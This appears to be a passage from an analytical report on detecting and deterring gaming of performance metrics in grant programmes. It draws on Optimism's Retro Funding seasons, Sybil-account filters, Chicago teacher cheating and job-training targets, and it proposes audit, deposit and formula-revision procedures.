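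### Comparing the metric with an audit measure

A fund can begin by comparing user counts with an audit measure, such as a random survey of how many people would miss the apps. If user counts double and the survey finds no increase, the difference needs explaining. But the two measures never agree perfectly, so the fund has to find out whether they agree less than they did before it started paying based on user counts.

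*A general test for distortions in performance measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) turns this idea into a test by estimating how closely a measure follows the true goal before anyone is rewarded for it, and again afterwards. Suppose that before the fund pays for users, an app with 1,000 more users than another has on average 80 more people who would miss it. Once the fund pays, some developers run scripts that create fake users, and an app with 1,000 more users has on average only 30 more people who would miss it. If developers had worked harder on their apps instead, the figure should have stayed near 80.

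Courty and Marschke applied the test to an American job-training programme that paid local agencies extra for meeting targets such as the share of trainees in work. The real goal was to raise what trainees could earn, and a randomised trial had produced data on that. At first, the government recorded whether trainees had a job when they left the programme. In the early 1990s it began checking three months later instead, so the researchers could compare the later measure's link with the goal before and after the measure counted towards the targets. In their chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), they report "some evidence" that the link weakened, but Sloof and van Praag (2015), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, call the support weak. A plausible mechanism is that agencies could offer quick fixes, such as transport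 allowances, that kept people in work until the day of the check.

Drift can also weaken the link between a metric and its goal. If factories close in some towns, whether a trainee has a job after three months depends more on the town and less on the training. A comparison group helps distinguish drift from gaming. Sloof and van Praag studied American companies that began paying executives by economic value added, a measure of profit after the cost of capital. They allowed for changes in the economy and for the companies having chosen the measure themselves, and still concluded that it was distorted.

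The test also requires an estimate of the goal itself, which most funds can afford only for a small sample. It can't distinguish gaming from misdirected effort, since both weaken the link between the metric and the goal.

### Official growth and night-time lights

Governments report their own economic growth and have reasons to exaggerate it. Satellite measurements of night-time light offer a check, because governments gain nothing by inflating them. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) found that the same increase in light is associated with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. The difference suggests that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%.

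Light might follow output differently in autocracies for innocent reasons, such as more farming or a poorer electricity grid. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Martinez examined economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification, and none explained the gap. The gap was also wider when governments had more to gain from exaggerating, for example before elections, in years of low growth and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the inflated figures were mainly for public investment and government consumption. Outsiders cannot check those figures as they can check trade figures, which autocracies did not inflate.

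These details are more persuasive than the 35%. A poor electricity grid wouldn't get worse before each election, and it would affect the trade figures too. A fund can look for the same pattern by splitting the user count into users that others can verify, such as customers who paid by card, and users that only the developer can see. If all the growth is in the second group, the fund should ask why.

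The comparison describes autocracies on average, so it can't show that a particular country's figure for a given year is false. Democracies may overstate growth too. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues, who also used night-time lights, found that overstating growth by about 1% was associated with a later 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

### Thresholds and deadlines

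People who game a metric often leave traces near a threshold, such as the 420 addresses that Optimism required of a project. If project sizes vary smoothly, about as many projects should have 400 to 419 addresses as have 420 to 439. If the fund expects 12 in each range but finds 3 in the lower and 21 in the upper, about nine projects have probably made a special effort to reach 420.

Bunching may reflect honest effort. Courty and Marschke cite a study in which students' marks clustered just above grade boundaries, apparently because students near a boundary adjusted how hard they worked. A developer with 405 addresses might likewise advertise until 15 more people try the app. The fund also can't tell which nine of the 21 projects would otherwise have fallen short. Bunching helps the fund decide which projects to investigate, but it doesn't justify refusing a payment.

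Deadlines can give clearer evidence of gaming when it would produce an unusual pattern in reporting dates. In the job-training programme, agencies could choose any day in the 90 days after a trainee finished to report whether that person had a job. An agency did best by reporting employed trainees immediately and the others on the day they found work, or on day 90 if they had not found any by then. Courty and Marschke found that agencies did choose dates strategically. This raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without any improvement in the training.

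At the end of the year, an agency also had to decide what to do with trainees who had finished but were still unemployed. If it had reported N people, E of them in work, and its target was a share S, it could report this many more unemployed people and still meet the target:

E / S − N.

Take a target of 60%, an agency that has reported 200 people, and 40 unemployed trainees waiting.

| In work, of 200 reported | Unemployed trainees the agency reports now | Reason |
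|---|---|---|
| 150 (75%) | All 40 | It still finishes at 62.5% |
| 130 (65%) | 16 | A 17th would take it below 60% |
| 110 (55%) | All 40 | It has already missed the target, so it clears them out before next year |

We would therefore expect agencies far above or far below the target to remove unemployed trainees from their rolls quickly, and agencies just above it to do so slowly. Courty and Marschke found this pattern among trainees who finished in the last three months of the year, and it is hard to explain without gaming.

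They also found signs that the timing harmed trainees. Trainees had smaller earnings gains at agencies that manipulated dates more. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, when the programme year ended, and people who trained that month also gained less. If the agencies had only moved paperwork, the government could have lowered every employment rate by the same proportion and lost little.

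The usual innocent explanation for a spike before a deadline is seasonal variation. One study of company sales compared similar firms whose financial years ended in different months. Sales varied more around the end of each firm's own financial year, so Christmas shopping couldn't explain the pattern. But it wasn't possible to tell from the study whether sales staff had shifted their effort or only the dates on their reports.

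### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Researchers seldom learn whether their suspicions were right. The economists Jacob and Levitt were an exception in *Rotten Apples* (2003), their study of teachers and school staff who changed pupils' answers or gave them the answers. *Rotten Apples* analysed multiple-choice reading and mathematics tests taken by Chicago pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000.

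Their method combines two kinds of evidence. One is a large rise in a class's scores, followed by an unusually small rise or a fall when the same pupils take the next year's test. Pupils keep at least some of what a good teacher taught them, but a forged answer sheet does nothing for next year's score. Jacob and Levitt rank each class's gain from 0 (the smallest in the city) to 1 (the largest) and calculate

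(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If its pupils kept more of their progress and the class ranked 0.60 in the second year, it would score 1.06.

The other evidence comes from the answers themselves. Jacob and Levitt measure four things:

- how unlikely it is that the class's most surprising block of identical answers arose by chance;
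- how similar the pupils' answers are over the whole test;
- how much that similarity varies between questions, since someone who alters a few questions leaves the others alone;
- how often pupils get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with pupils elsewhere who have the same total score.

Suspicious answer patterns and extreme swings in scores can each have innocent explanations. A class that spent weeks on fractions will give similar answers about fractions, and a good year can be followed by a bad one. But these explanations give little reason to expect both signs in the same classroom. As answers become more suspicious, the chance of an extreme swing in scores rises only slightly at first, then sharply among the most suspicious classes. Jacob and Levitt extend the slight rise to the most suspicious classes and attribute the excess above it to cheating.

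This gives an estimate that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classrooms on any one test, depending on the cutoffs they use. The estimate for cheating on at least one of the year's four tests is 3.4% to 5.6%, which they summarise as 4% to 5%. They can estimate how many classrooms cheated without being sure about any particular one.

When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the excess disappeared. They also simulated cheating and found that the method misses a lot of it. The method caught only 4% of cases in which someone corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, and at best a little over half of cases in which someone corrected six answers for half the class. An honest teacher whose class improved by as much as in the second case had a 2% chance of being flagged as a cheat.

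They left out one common practice. In many classes, almost every pupil ended the test with the same letter repeated, presumably because the teacher had filled in the blanks or told pupils to. A teacher could defend this as ordinary advice about guessing, and no one could disprove that from the answers alone.

In 2002, the head of the city's schools invited the two economists to help choose classes for a retest (Jacob and Levitt, *Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). They had to rely on past scores and that spring's answers, because the following year's scores didn't exist yet. A few weeks after the original test, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and closely guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

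| Group | Reading gain on the original test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without unusually large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

If scores had fallen because pupils tried less hard on a retest that didn't count, the last two groups should have fallen as far as the first two. The results for mathematics were less clear. Both groups with suspicious answers lost more than 10 points, and the group with large gains but ordinary answers lost 3.3.

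The city investigated 29 classrooms where scores had fallen by more than a year's progress on the retest. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a fall, while blocks of identical answers predicted it rather poorly, even though they look suspicious. A fund that ranks projects by suspicious signs should thoroughly check a few dozen projects, including some that don't look suspicious, and use the results to adjust the weight it gives each sign.

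### Linking accounts to one owner

To find Sybil accounts, an investigator has to look at individual accounts and the connections between them. On a public blockchain, anyone can see which account first funded a new one and where the money went next. If one address funds 300 accounts within an hour, and those accounts all use the same five apps in the same order and then send their remaining money to a single account, they probably have one owner.

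A single connection proves much less. Thousands of strangers withdraw money from the same exchange, so their accounts all have the same funder. The investigator can ignore transfers from known exchanges, but then a cheat can hide by funding each fake account from an exchange. A promotion can bring a crowd to an app on one afternoon, and people who follow the same online tutorial will perform the same steps. Anyone can also link a stranger's account to their own by sending it a few cents.

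Projects that give tokens to past users face this problem on a large scale, because each extra account can earn its owner another share. Hop, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, excluded 10,253 of 43,058 otherwise eligible addresses as Sybils in 2022 and invited the public to report more. In 2024, LayerZero, which connects blockchains, let people who confessed to running Sybil accounts keep 15% of their tokens, and informants could earn 10% of the tokens meant for the accounts they exposed.

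Someone who cares only about the average payoff would accept LayerZero's offer if the chance of being caught was above 85%, so the confessions probably came from the more careless or nervous account owners. Paying informants brings in people with time and skill, but it also rewards them for accusing anybody who looks guilty. The accused therefore need to see the evidence and be able to answer it. But successful appeals reveal only some of the mistakes, because a person who expected $50 may not spend an evening proving that two accounts belong to two people. An experienced cheat may also appeal for every account.

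### How many flagged accounts are real

An accurate filter can still flag mostly real accounts when fakes are rare. Suppose a fund runs a filter on 10,000 accounts, and it catches 90% of the fake ones and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. If 500 of the accounts are fake, the filter flags 450 fake accounts and 475 real ones.

| | If 20% are fake | If 2% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts flagged | 1,800 of 2,000 | 180 of 200 |
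| Real accounts flagged | 400 of 8,000 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are real | 18% | 73% |

The filter is equally good in both columns, but the second has so few fakes that the 5% of real accounts it wrongly flags outnumber them. A fund therefore can't assume that a filter that worked well on a heavily farmed token distribution will produce reliable flags in a programme that attracts few fakes. The same problem arises if the filter scares off most of the fakes, because a larger share of the accounts it flags will then be real. At the other extreme, in a pool like the sign-ups to Optimism's forecasting trial, where about nine in ten looked like bots, under 1% of this filter's flags would be wrong.

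Chicago had a similar reason to retest classes before punishing anyone. If 50 of 1,000 classrooms cheat and the method catches half, it flags 25 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 950 honest classrooms, that adds 19, so 43% of the accused would be innocent. (The true share was probably lower, since the 2% applies to unusually effective teachers.)

A second filter helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the fund excludes only accounts that fail both filters, each with the error rates above. With 2% fakes, it excludes 162 fakes and about 25 real accounts, so only 13% of the excluded accounts are real. However, it misses 38 fakes instead of 20. Two filters that both rely on shared funding would do much worse, because a real customer of a popular exchange could fail both.

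How much these errors matter also depends on what the fund is paying for. In a token distribution, each wrongly flagged person loses money. A fund that pays projects by user count doesn't have to judge individual accounts, because it can correct the total. If the filter flags F of N accounts, the estimated number of fakes is

(F − 0.05 × N) / (0.90 − 0.05).

With 2,200 flags among 10,000 accounts, this gives 2,000 fakes, and the fund can pay for 8,000 users without knowing which they are.

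The correction works only if the error rates are the same for every project. Some wallets create a new address for each app, and because these addresses have no history, a filter might wrongly flag 30% of the people who use them. An honest project with 1,000 such users would have 300 flags, and the formula would count about 294 of its users as fakes. The fund can look for such cases by thoroughly investigating 100 randomly chosen flagged accounts. If 18 turn out to be real, the share of real users among all flagged accounts is probably between about 10% and 26%. The fund should also check some unflagged accounts from each kind of project, because any fakes the filter missed will be among them.

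### Random audits and what a cheat can lose

Filters catch people who behave in ways that somebody thought of in advance. A random audit also reaches the cheats whose data look ordinary. An auditor might interview a sample of users, or ask a developer to explain where last month's customers came from. The fund can't do this for everyone, so it relies on the threat. If p is the chance that a cheat is caught, L everything a caught cheat loses, including any payment the fund withholds, and g the gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay when

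p × L > g.

If cheating gains someone $2,000 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the loss from being caught has to exceed $20,000 to deter it. If the auditor recognises only half of the cheating in the cases audited, the chance of being caught falls to 5% and the loss has to exceed $40,000.

Anonymous participants with nothing at stake can't lose that much. The fund can only refuse to pay the $2,000, so L equals g, and the condition fails whenever the chance of being caught is below 100%. A banned cheat opens new accounts and tries again. Frequent audits still reduce the average payout to cheats, which matters if the fakes were expensive. If 1,000 fakes cost $400 in total, an attempt to gain $2,000 loses money on average only when the fund catches more than 80% of such attempts.

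A deposit gives the fund something to take. If a caught cheat loses both the payment and a deposit D, the condition becomes

D > g × (1 − p) / p.

If a developer can gain $2,000 by gaming the metric and has a 10% chance of being caught, the deposit has to exceed $18,000 to deter it. Doubling the chance to 20% reduces that to $8,000. An honest developer gets the money back, but at 5% interest, tying up $18,000 costs $75 a month. If auditors wrongly condemn 1% of the honest projects they examine, an honest developer also loses an average of $18 a month. A bigger problem is that many small developers don't have $18,000.

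Delayed payment avoids this by using money that the developer has already earned. In the earlier example, a developer with 1,000 real users received $2,500 a month, and 1,000 fakes added $2,045. Suppose the fund holds all payments for six months, audits a random 10% of projects each month, and cancels the whole sum if it finds fakes. Over six months, the fakes would bring in $12,270, but the developer would be risking $27,270. The chance of at least one audit is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so the average loss is about $12,800, which is more than the fakes would bring in. With monthly payments, the developer would risk only $4,545 at a time, with a 10% chance of an audit, so cheating would still be very profitable.

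The delay works because this developer has honest income to lose. Someone whose project consists entirely of fakes risks only the proceeds of the fraud, and still collects them 53% of the time. The fund could therefore ask new and unknown projects for a deposit and delay payments to established ones. However, a developer who lives on the grant may find a six-month wait as hard as a deposit.

Random checks can be too rare to deter anyone. Chicago could retest at most 120 of almost 7,000 classrooms, so random selection would have given each less than a 2% chance of a retest. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous ten years in which the city had disciplined anyone for cheating on the test. Targeting suspicious classes made a retest considerably more likely for the worst offenders. But none of the four anonymously accused classes would have been listed as suspicious without the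 accusations, so some audits should follow up accusations and some should remain random. Random audits also show how common cheating is among projects that nobody suspects.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, study a similar problem in federated learning, where several organisations train one AI model together without sharing their data. The coordinator sees what each participant submits but not how they produced it. They give a simple procedure for dividing a limited number of audits and prove that it is at least 63% as good as the best possible division at finding the participants most able to manipulate the metric. They also find that penalties can be too strong, because harsh ones discourage harmless cooperation along with gaming. Their evidence comes from theory and simulations, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to a real fund.

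### Publishing the detection rule

Publishing a detection rule shows people how to get around it. If a fund announces that it excludes groups of 20 or more accounts with the same funder, someone with 1,000 fake accounts will split them among 53 funding addresses to keep each group under 20, which costs almost nothing. People also work out rules that nobody has published. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe the job-training programme as a feedback loop in which the government set measures and local managers learned to game them.

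Jacob and Levitt's simulations suggest how much a better-informed cheating teacher could lower the risk of detection by scattering the changed answers instead of changing a consecutive block. When three answers were changed for a quarter of the class, scattering them cut the detection rate from 4% to 2%. When six were changed for half the class, it cut the rate from just under 60% to 34%. Very extensive cheating was almost always detected with either method, so a teacher trying to avoid detection also had to limit the number of changes.

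Some rules still work after publication because evading them costs a lot of money or brings less benefit. A teacher who knows that results on hard and easy questions will be compared can correct only the easy answers, but most pupils have already got those right, so there is less to gain. A fund that counts an account only after it has paid $10 in network fees over six months can publish that rule, since 1,000 fake accounts would cost $10,000. Rules that depend on an arbitrary cut-off, such as 20 accounts or one hour, are the ones to keep private.

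However, secret detection rules harm honest users, who can't avoid looking suspicious if they don't know what looks suspicious, and who can't easily appeal against a rule they can't see. Like secret metrics, these rules can also leak. Appeals make this easier, because a cheat can appeal for ten slightly different fakes and see which ones are accepted.

The fund can limit these problems by publishing what it forbids, the penalties, and how often it carries out random audits. An audit rate deters people only if they believe it, so there is no point in hiding it. Someone accused of running Sybil accounts should see the evidence about those accounts, and an independent reviewer should be able to see the whole rule. Once a round is over and the fund has stopped using a cut-off, it can publish the cut-off and how many flagged accounts turned out to be real.

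Nobody can alter blockchain records later, which also gives the fund an advantage that a school doesn't have. Suppose the fund bans Sybil accounts in January and holds payments until July. If it finds a new way to detect these accounts in June, it can apply the method to all activity since January. The developers can't fairly complain that they didn't know the method, because they knew Sybil accounts were forbidden.

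## Revising a metric on a schedule people can rely on

A fund that caught every fake account would still have to change its metric eventually, because a measure can stop distinguishing good performers from bad ones even when everyone is honest. But developers plan months of work around whatever the fund pays for, and they will stop relying on a formula that changes without warning. The fund therefore has to decide in advance when and how it may change the metric.

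### How a measure wears out

In 1994, Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described four processes that make a performance measure less useful over time. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) applies their account to public services, and the account also fits a fund that pays apps for loading quickly. In positive learning, developers improve until almost every app loads within a second, and speed no longer shows which apps are good. In selection, the slow apps close, and the survivors all score about the same. These two processes can make a measure less useful because it worked. In perverse learning, developers discover that the fund times only the opening screen, so they speed up nothing else. In suppression, people ignore differences in performance that still exist.

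In *The running down of performance measures* (2003), Meyer argues that when people improve what is measured, the differences between their scores usually shrink, whether or not the underlying performance gets better. His examples in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002) include baseball players' batting averages and the number of emergency shutdowns at the best and worst nuclear plants.

Smaller differences between apps are a problem because luck still affects their scores as much as before. Suppose luck adds an error with a variance of 1 to each app's score. If true quality has a variance of 4, an app that scores 2 points above average is probably about 1.6 points better than average. Once the variance in quality has fallen to 0.25, the same lead suggests an advantage of only 0.4 points. By then, a fund that still pays large prizes to the top scorers is paying mostly for luck. The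 fund may not want to drop the measure, since apps could become slow again, but it could make a loading time of one second a condition of entry and use something else to decide how much each app receives.

Drift can make a measure misleading even if performance still varies. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a study of the Dutch police, who were solving a smaller share of crimes but arresting more offenders. One reason was that the police more often caught groups who had committed a crime together. Suppose the police record 1,000 crimes and arrest 200 people who each committed two of them alone. They have solved 40%. If they later arrest 300 people who together account for only 300 of 1,000 crimes, arrests have risen by half, but the share of crimes solved has fallen to 30%. Crime had also become more violent, and the indicator counted serious and minor crimes equally. The study concluded that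 the falling share reflected a problem with the indicator rather than poor police performance.

According to van Thiel and Leeuw, the risk is greater when a few indicators cover only part of the work, when they never change, and when an organisation writes its own indicators. But a funder that writes all the indicators itself learns only what it thought to ask. Meyer and Gupta recommend several uncorrelated measures that vary over time but remain comparable. This is difficult because every change to a measure makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

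### Fixed dates, warning signs and expiry

The simplest arrangement is to review the metric at fixed intervals, such as every six months. Developers then know when the formula might change and can plan around that date, but so can cheats. If someone finds a loophole at a random time, the fund will keep paying for it for three months on average, and longer if it gives notice before correcting the formula.

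A review triggered by a warning sign can start sooner than a scheduled one, but the fund has to choose the sign carefully. Before Season 7 of Optimism's funding, a member of the Open Source Observer team suggested flagging results that change dramatically over a short period. Suppose a fund reviews its formula whenever any project's reward doubles within a month, and each honest project has a 1% chance of triggering a review in a given month. With 200 honest projects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% every month. A sign based on the whole programme is more useful, such as a wide gap between user counts and an audit measure. If such a gap appears by chance in 5% of months, and one month's result doesn't affect the next, the chance of it appearing in two given consecutive months is 1 in 400.

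With automatic expiry, the metric loses its authority on a set date unless someone renews it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep it. Optimism approved its funding budgets by season, so the end of Season 7 raised the question of whether to continue Retro Funding at all. In the forum discussion of *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, by Optimism's Budget Board, the delegate GFX Labs complained of "years of playing whack-a-mole" with projects that exploited the programme. It wanted the proposal to show that the funding was better than destroying the tokens. The board had first suggested 87 million OP for a year, then 20 million for the season. It settled on 5 million, 69% less than in Season 7.

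Expiry protects a fund only if renewal requires an active decision. The Season 8 budget for apps was decided under a rule that passes a proposal unless enough people vote against it. Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) records that 137 citizens, 13.7% of the voters representing users, opposed the budget, and it passed. Under such a rule, a metric that no longer works can survive because nobody is paying attention. If renewal instead requires a vote in favor, a good metric can lapse for the same reason.

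A fund can combine the three. It makes ordinary changes only on the fixed date. If a warning sign appears, it can hold suspicious payments and start the review early, but it can't rewrite the formula that week. The arrangement expires after a year or two unless people vote to renew it, and the fund says beforehand what it will owe developers if it expires.

### The gm apps of Season 7

Optimism's Season 7 had a fixed length and a promise of regular monitoring, but no clear rule for changing its evaluation algorithm. The *Season 7* proposal said that citizens, the programme's voters, would choose the first version, which would then evolve with their feedback. A forum participant asked for a veto in case somebody gamed the algorithm. They were told that citizens would probably get to reconsider if the results deviated significantly from expectations, but nobody said how large a deviation would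 count.

In March 2025, voters chose between three algorithms for evaluating projects in an Optimism funding round. Superscale favoured projects with high current use, Acceleratooor favoured growth, and Goldilocks favoured retention. Goldilocks won, as Cervone (2025) reports in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round*. It gave deposits, transactions, gas fees and users a weight of 0.25 each, although Open Source Observer wrote in its guide to the three algorithms that users were "not heavily weighted" in any of them.

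When Optimism announced the first payments, which covered activity in February, *Improving metrics and evaluation algos for Retro Funding* (2025) said that work on improving the algorithms would begin the next day. It invited people to propose changes through a public list of issues, which the maintainers reviewed every week. Developers therefore knew that the formula would change, but not how or when.

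Some very simple projects soon scored well, especially on number of users. They included memecoins (tokens based on a joke or an internet meme) and apps for posting "gm" ("good morning") to the blockchain. A gm app needs only a tap from each user, so it can collect as many users as an app that took years to build. A thread on Optimism's forum opened with the question of whether the programme should reward such projects and, if so, how generously.

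One of the algorithm's maintainers replied that Optimism had already changed how it treated users. In April, it began to count people verified by World, the iris-scanning scheme, alongside Farcaster users. In May, it cut the weight on users by 30%. The maintainer gave the results for one app, OnchainGM:

| | April 2025 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnchainGM's transactions | 243,000 | 353,000 | +45% |
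| Weight on users in the formula | 0.25 | 0.175 | −30% |
| OnchainGM's reward | 25,000 OP | 15,000 OP | −40% |

The lower weight can't explain the whole fall. If OnchainGM's entire score had come from its users and no other project's score had changed, cutting the weight by 30% would have reduced its reward to about 17,500 OP. If Optimism had also spread the lost weight evenly over the other three metrics, other projects' scores could have risen by up to 10%, but OnchainGM would still have received almost 16,000 OP. These are extreme cases, because OnchainGM also earned something for its transactions and the cut also lowered the scores of other projects with many users.

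Changes among the other projects could have accounted for much of the fall. Optimism was dividing a fixed pool of about 1.33 million OP a month, and it scored each project's users relative to the highest count. If a gm app has 5,000 counted users, the leading app has 10,000 and the lowest has none, the gm app scores 0.5. If the leader then grows to 20,000, the gm app's score drops to 0.25 even if it keeps all its users. Apps serving World users were growing quickly that spring, so a similar jump in the highest count was quite possible once Optimism counted their users.

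The maintainer acknowledged that both the algorithm and the mix of projects had changed, but didn't say how much each contributed. Anyone could have estimated this by running April's formula on May's data, because Optimism's public repository keeps the data, weights and results for each month. If the result for OnchainGM were 17,000 OP, for example, changes in activity would account for 8,000 OP of its fall and changes in the formula for the other 2,000.

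### Farming, notice and a doubtful metric

Grant reviewers for Optimism, writing in a personal capacity, thought the formula overvalued these apps. One compared a gm app's reward of 25,000 OP a month with almost six months' pay for an expert reviewer. The app held no deposits and did nothing for the season's stated purpose of connecting Optimism's blockchains. The reviewer expected such rewards to attract many copies. Another participant pointed out that scripts and referral schemes made gm apps easy to farm.

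Those are good reasons to pay gm apps less, but nobody in the thread showed how many of the posts came from scripts. Some people may have posted in the hope of qualifying for a future token giveaway, and others because they enjoyed it. If the posters were real people, this was misdirected effort, which called for a new formula rather than a penalty. The thread's opening post also defended the apps by fairly pointing out that the leading exchanges and lending markets, which received far larger rewards, benefited from speculation not very different from memecoin trading.

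The developer of one gm app objected that Optimism had changed weights that citizens had voted for, without a new vote, an open discussion or any notice to participants. The developer asked why a user's action should be worth more in February than in June. Optimism's repository partly supports this complaint. Each month, the maintainers collected the data, reviewed the weights and then ran the formula, so a developer working in May couldn't know how much that month's users would count.

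Voters in Optimism's fourth round also set the weights after most of the work was done, but everyone knew in advance that they would. In Season 7, the voters had already made their choice. The developer had a weaker claim to the lost money, because Optimism had said from the start that the algorithm would evolve, and a 45% increase in transactions didn't mean that the app had become 45% more useful.

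An employee of OP Labs, the company that develops Optimism's software, speaking personally, thought the mistake was made much earlier. The employee saw little point in counting people who had used an app at least once, and doubted that anyone could count unique users accurately. All three algorithms gave some weight to user counts, so voters who thought them a bad metric had no way to reject them. The employee would have started by describing success, for example that the most active people on the network depend on a project. On this view, the May revision only reduced the weight of a metric that should never have been in the formula.

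Another participant suggested limiting what these apps could earn to the revenue or gas fees they generated. Someone who paid a dollar in fees to inflate an app's activity would have raised the limit by at most a dollar, so farming could not have made a profit. The limit would also have cut the rewards of honest apps whose usefulness doesn't show up in fees.

The drop in OnchainGM's reward was less than 1% of the month's pool. Optimism could have delayed the formula change by a few months at little cost, and the developer would have had far less reason to complain.

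### Season 8 and the pause

Optimism changed who controls the formula after Season 7. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that voters had found the algorithms too abstract. Many had picked the one that most favoured the projects they liked, which brought back the problems of voting on projects directly. The report also concludes that frequent large changes reduce trust, even when well intentioned, because builders need stability before they can rely on the rewards.

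Citizens therefore voted on the programme's budget and scope, but no longer on its algorithms. Open Source Observer now maintained the algorithms, with oversight from the Optimism Foundation, and anyone could still propose improvements. Optimism hoped that several organisations would eventually offer competing algorithms.

This addressed the first finding better than the second. Citizens had voted on the algorithm only once, in March, and the maintainers made the later changes. In Season 8, voters lost the choice, and it stayed with the people who had been revising the formula every month. Citizens could refuse to fund the programme if they disliked the results, but that is a blunt way to object to one weight. The formula was a revised version of the old one, and Optimism still listed monthly active users among its measures.

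The programme had also shrunk. *Optimism Gov Summary* (2025), a digest of governance news, counts 109 apps in the first payment of Season 8, while an earlier issue counts 158 in the last payment of Season 7.

The Foundation paused the programme in January 2026. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) said the pause would last at least 12 months, while Optimism concentrated on its core software and on business customers. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) ruled out new funding missions in Seasons 9 and 10. The Foundation also said it would propose other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP reserved for the programme. Neither document gives gaming as a reason for the pause, so the pause is not evidence that the formula failed. The Season 8 arrangement had run for only a few months, which was too short a time to show that it worked.

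Optimism still uses metrics, but gives people more discretion over the money. Later in 2026, it approved a Strategic Ecosystem Fund run by the Foundation. *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund* says the Foundation will judge the spending by deposits on Optimism's main blockchain and growth in business customers. When several forum participants asked for more public accountability, the Foundation replied that publishing the terms of individual deals would weaken its position in negotiations, and promised annual totals instead. Developers can't raise their payments by gaming a formula under this arrangement, but outsiders have no way to check whether a particular deal was worth its price.

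### A procedure for changing the formula

Season 7 shows which safeguards a revision needs. For a fund that pays monthly and allows changes every January and July, a revision might go like this:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The maintainers publish the proposed formula and their reasons |
| January to March | The old formula sets payments, and the maintainers run the new one alongside it |
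| Early April | A separate panel accepts or rejects the change |
| April to June | The old formula still sets payments, and developers prepare for the new one |
| July | The new formula applies to activity from 1 July onwards |

A fund should pay for each month's work using the formula in force when that month began. Otherwise it can change the price of work already done. This rule should cover the formula's definitions and lists as well as its weights. In Optimism's *Season 9 Governance Fund Missions*, for example, the main measure was deposits that let people trade certain pairs of tokens. Optimism listed the highest-priority pairs on a sheet that it planned to update continually, but it measured results at the end of the season. An applicant could therefore spend months attracting deposits for a pair that lost its priority before the results were measured.

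Giving notice of a formula change costs money when the old formula is overpaying someone. If it overpays gm apps by 10,000 OP a month, three months' notice costs 30,000 OP, or about 0.4% of Season 7's budget of 8 million OP for apps, which is a reasonable price for predictability. If somebody finds a way to take a third of the pool, the fund should immediately hold the suspicious payments and investigate them under the existing ban on fakes, while still paying everyone else by the old formula. The fund has to write this emergency power into the rules beforehand, with a deadline for releasing the money if the investigation finds nothing.

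Advance notice also gives cheats time to prepare. If the fund announces in April that accounts must be three months old by July, someone can create thousands of accounts that week. The fund can prevent this by accepting only accounts created before the announcement, though that excludes genuine newcomers until the next review.

The trial run shows who would gain and lose under the new formula, and often reveals mistakes. Meyer quotes Robert Kaplan, who helped devise the balanced scorecard, a set of measures for judging a company. Kaplan says firms want to use new measures for several months, or even a year, before they base pay on them. But a trial can't show how people will game the new formula, because nobody earns anything from it yet. So the maintainers should compare the formula with an audit measure again after it has been setting payments for a few months.

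The panel should judge the trial without knowing which project is which, since Season 7's voters tended to choose whatever favoured the projects they liked. The panel needs to know, for example, that the change halves the rewards of small social apps, but not the names of those apps. Developers who receive money should be able to comment, because they notice errors that nobody else would, but neither they nor the maintainers should sit on the panel. The maintainers also shouldn't be the only people who assess whether their revision worked.

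A public change log should give the old and new wording, the reason for the change, its expected effect, who approved it and the first month it applies to. Someone should later add the actual effect. Season 7 had most of the information for such a log, since anyone could look up the weights for each month, but the gm developer still felt that nobody had told participants about the change. The fund should send each entry to everyone the change affects, with an estimate of what they would have earned last month under the new formula.

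### Joining the old figures to the new

After a revision, people will still want to know whether the programme is doing better than last year, but the old and new metrics may be on different scales. A splice converts one into the other by using a period when the fund measured both. Suppose the old index reads 120 in June, when the new one reads 80. The conversion factor is

120 / 80 = 1.5.

If the new index rises to 88 in September, its value on the old scale is 88 × 1.5 = 132. Both the new index and the spliced series have risen by 10%. Without the splice, someone comparing 120 with 88 would conclude that the programme had shrunk by more than a quarter.

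Calculating the factor from a single month is risky, because any error in that month affects every later figure. Suppose that fake accounts had added 20 points to the old index in June, and that the index would have been 100 without them. The right factor would be 1.25, and September's figure would be 110. The factor based on the inflated index gives 132, even though the new metric excludes the fake accounts. If the fund knows when the gaming began and has the data, it can calculate the new index for a month before then and splice there instead.

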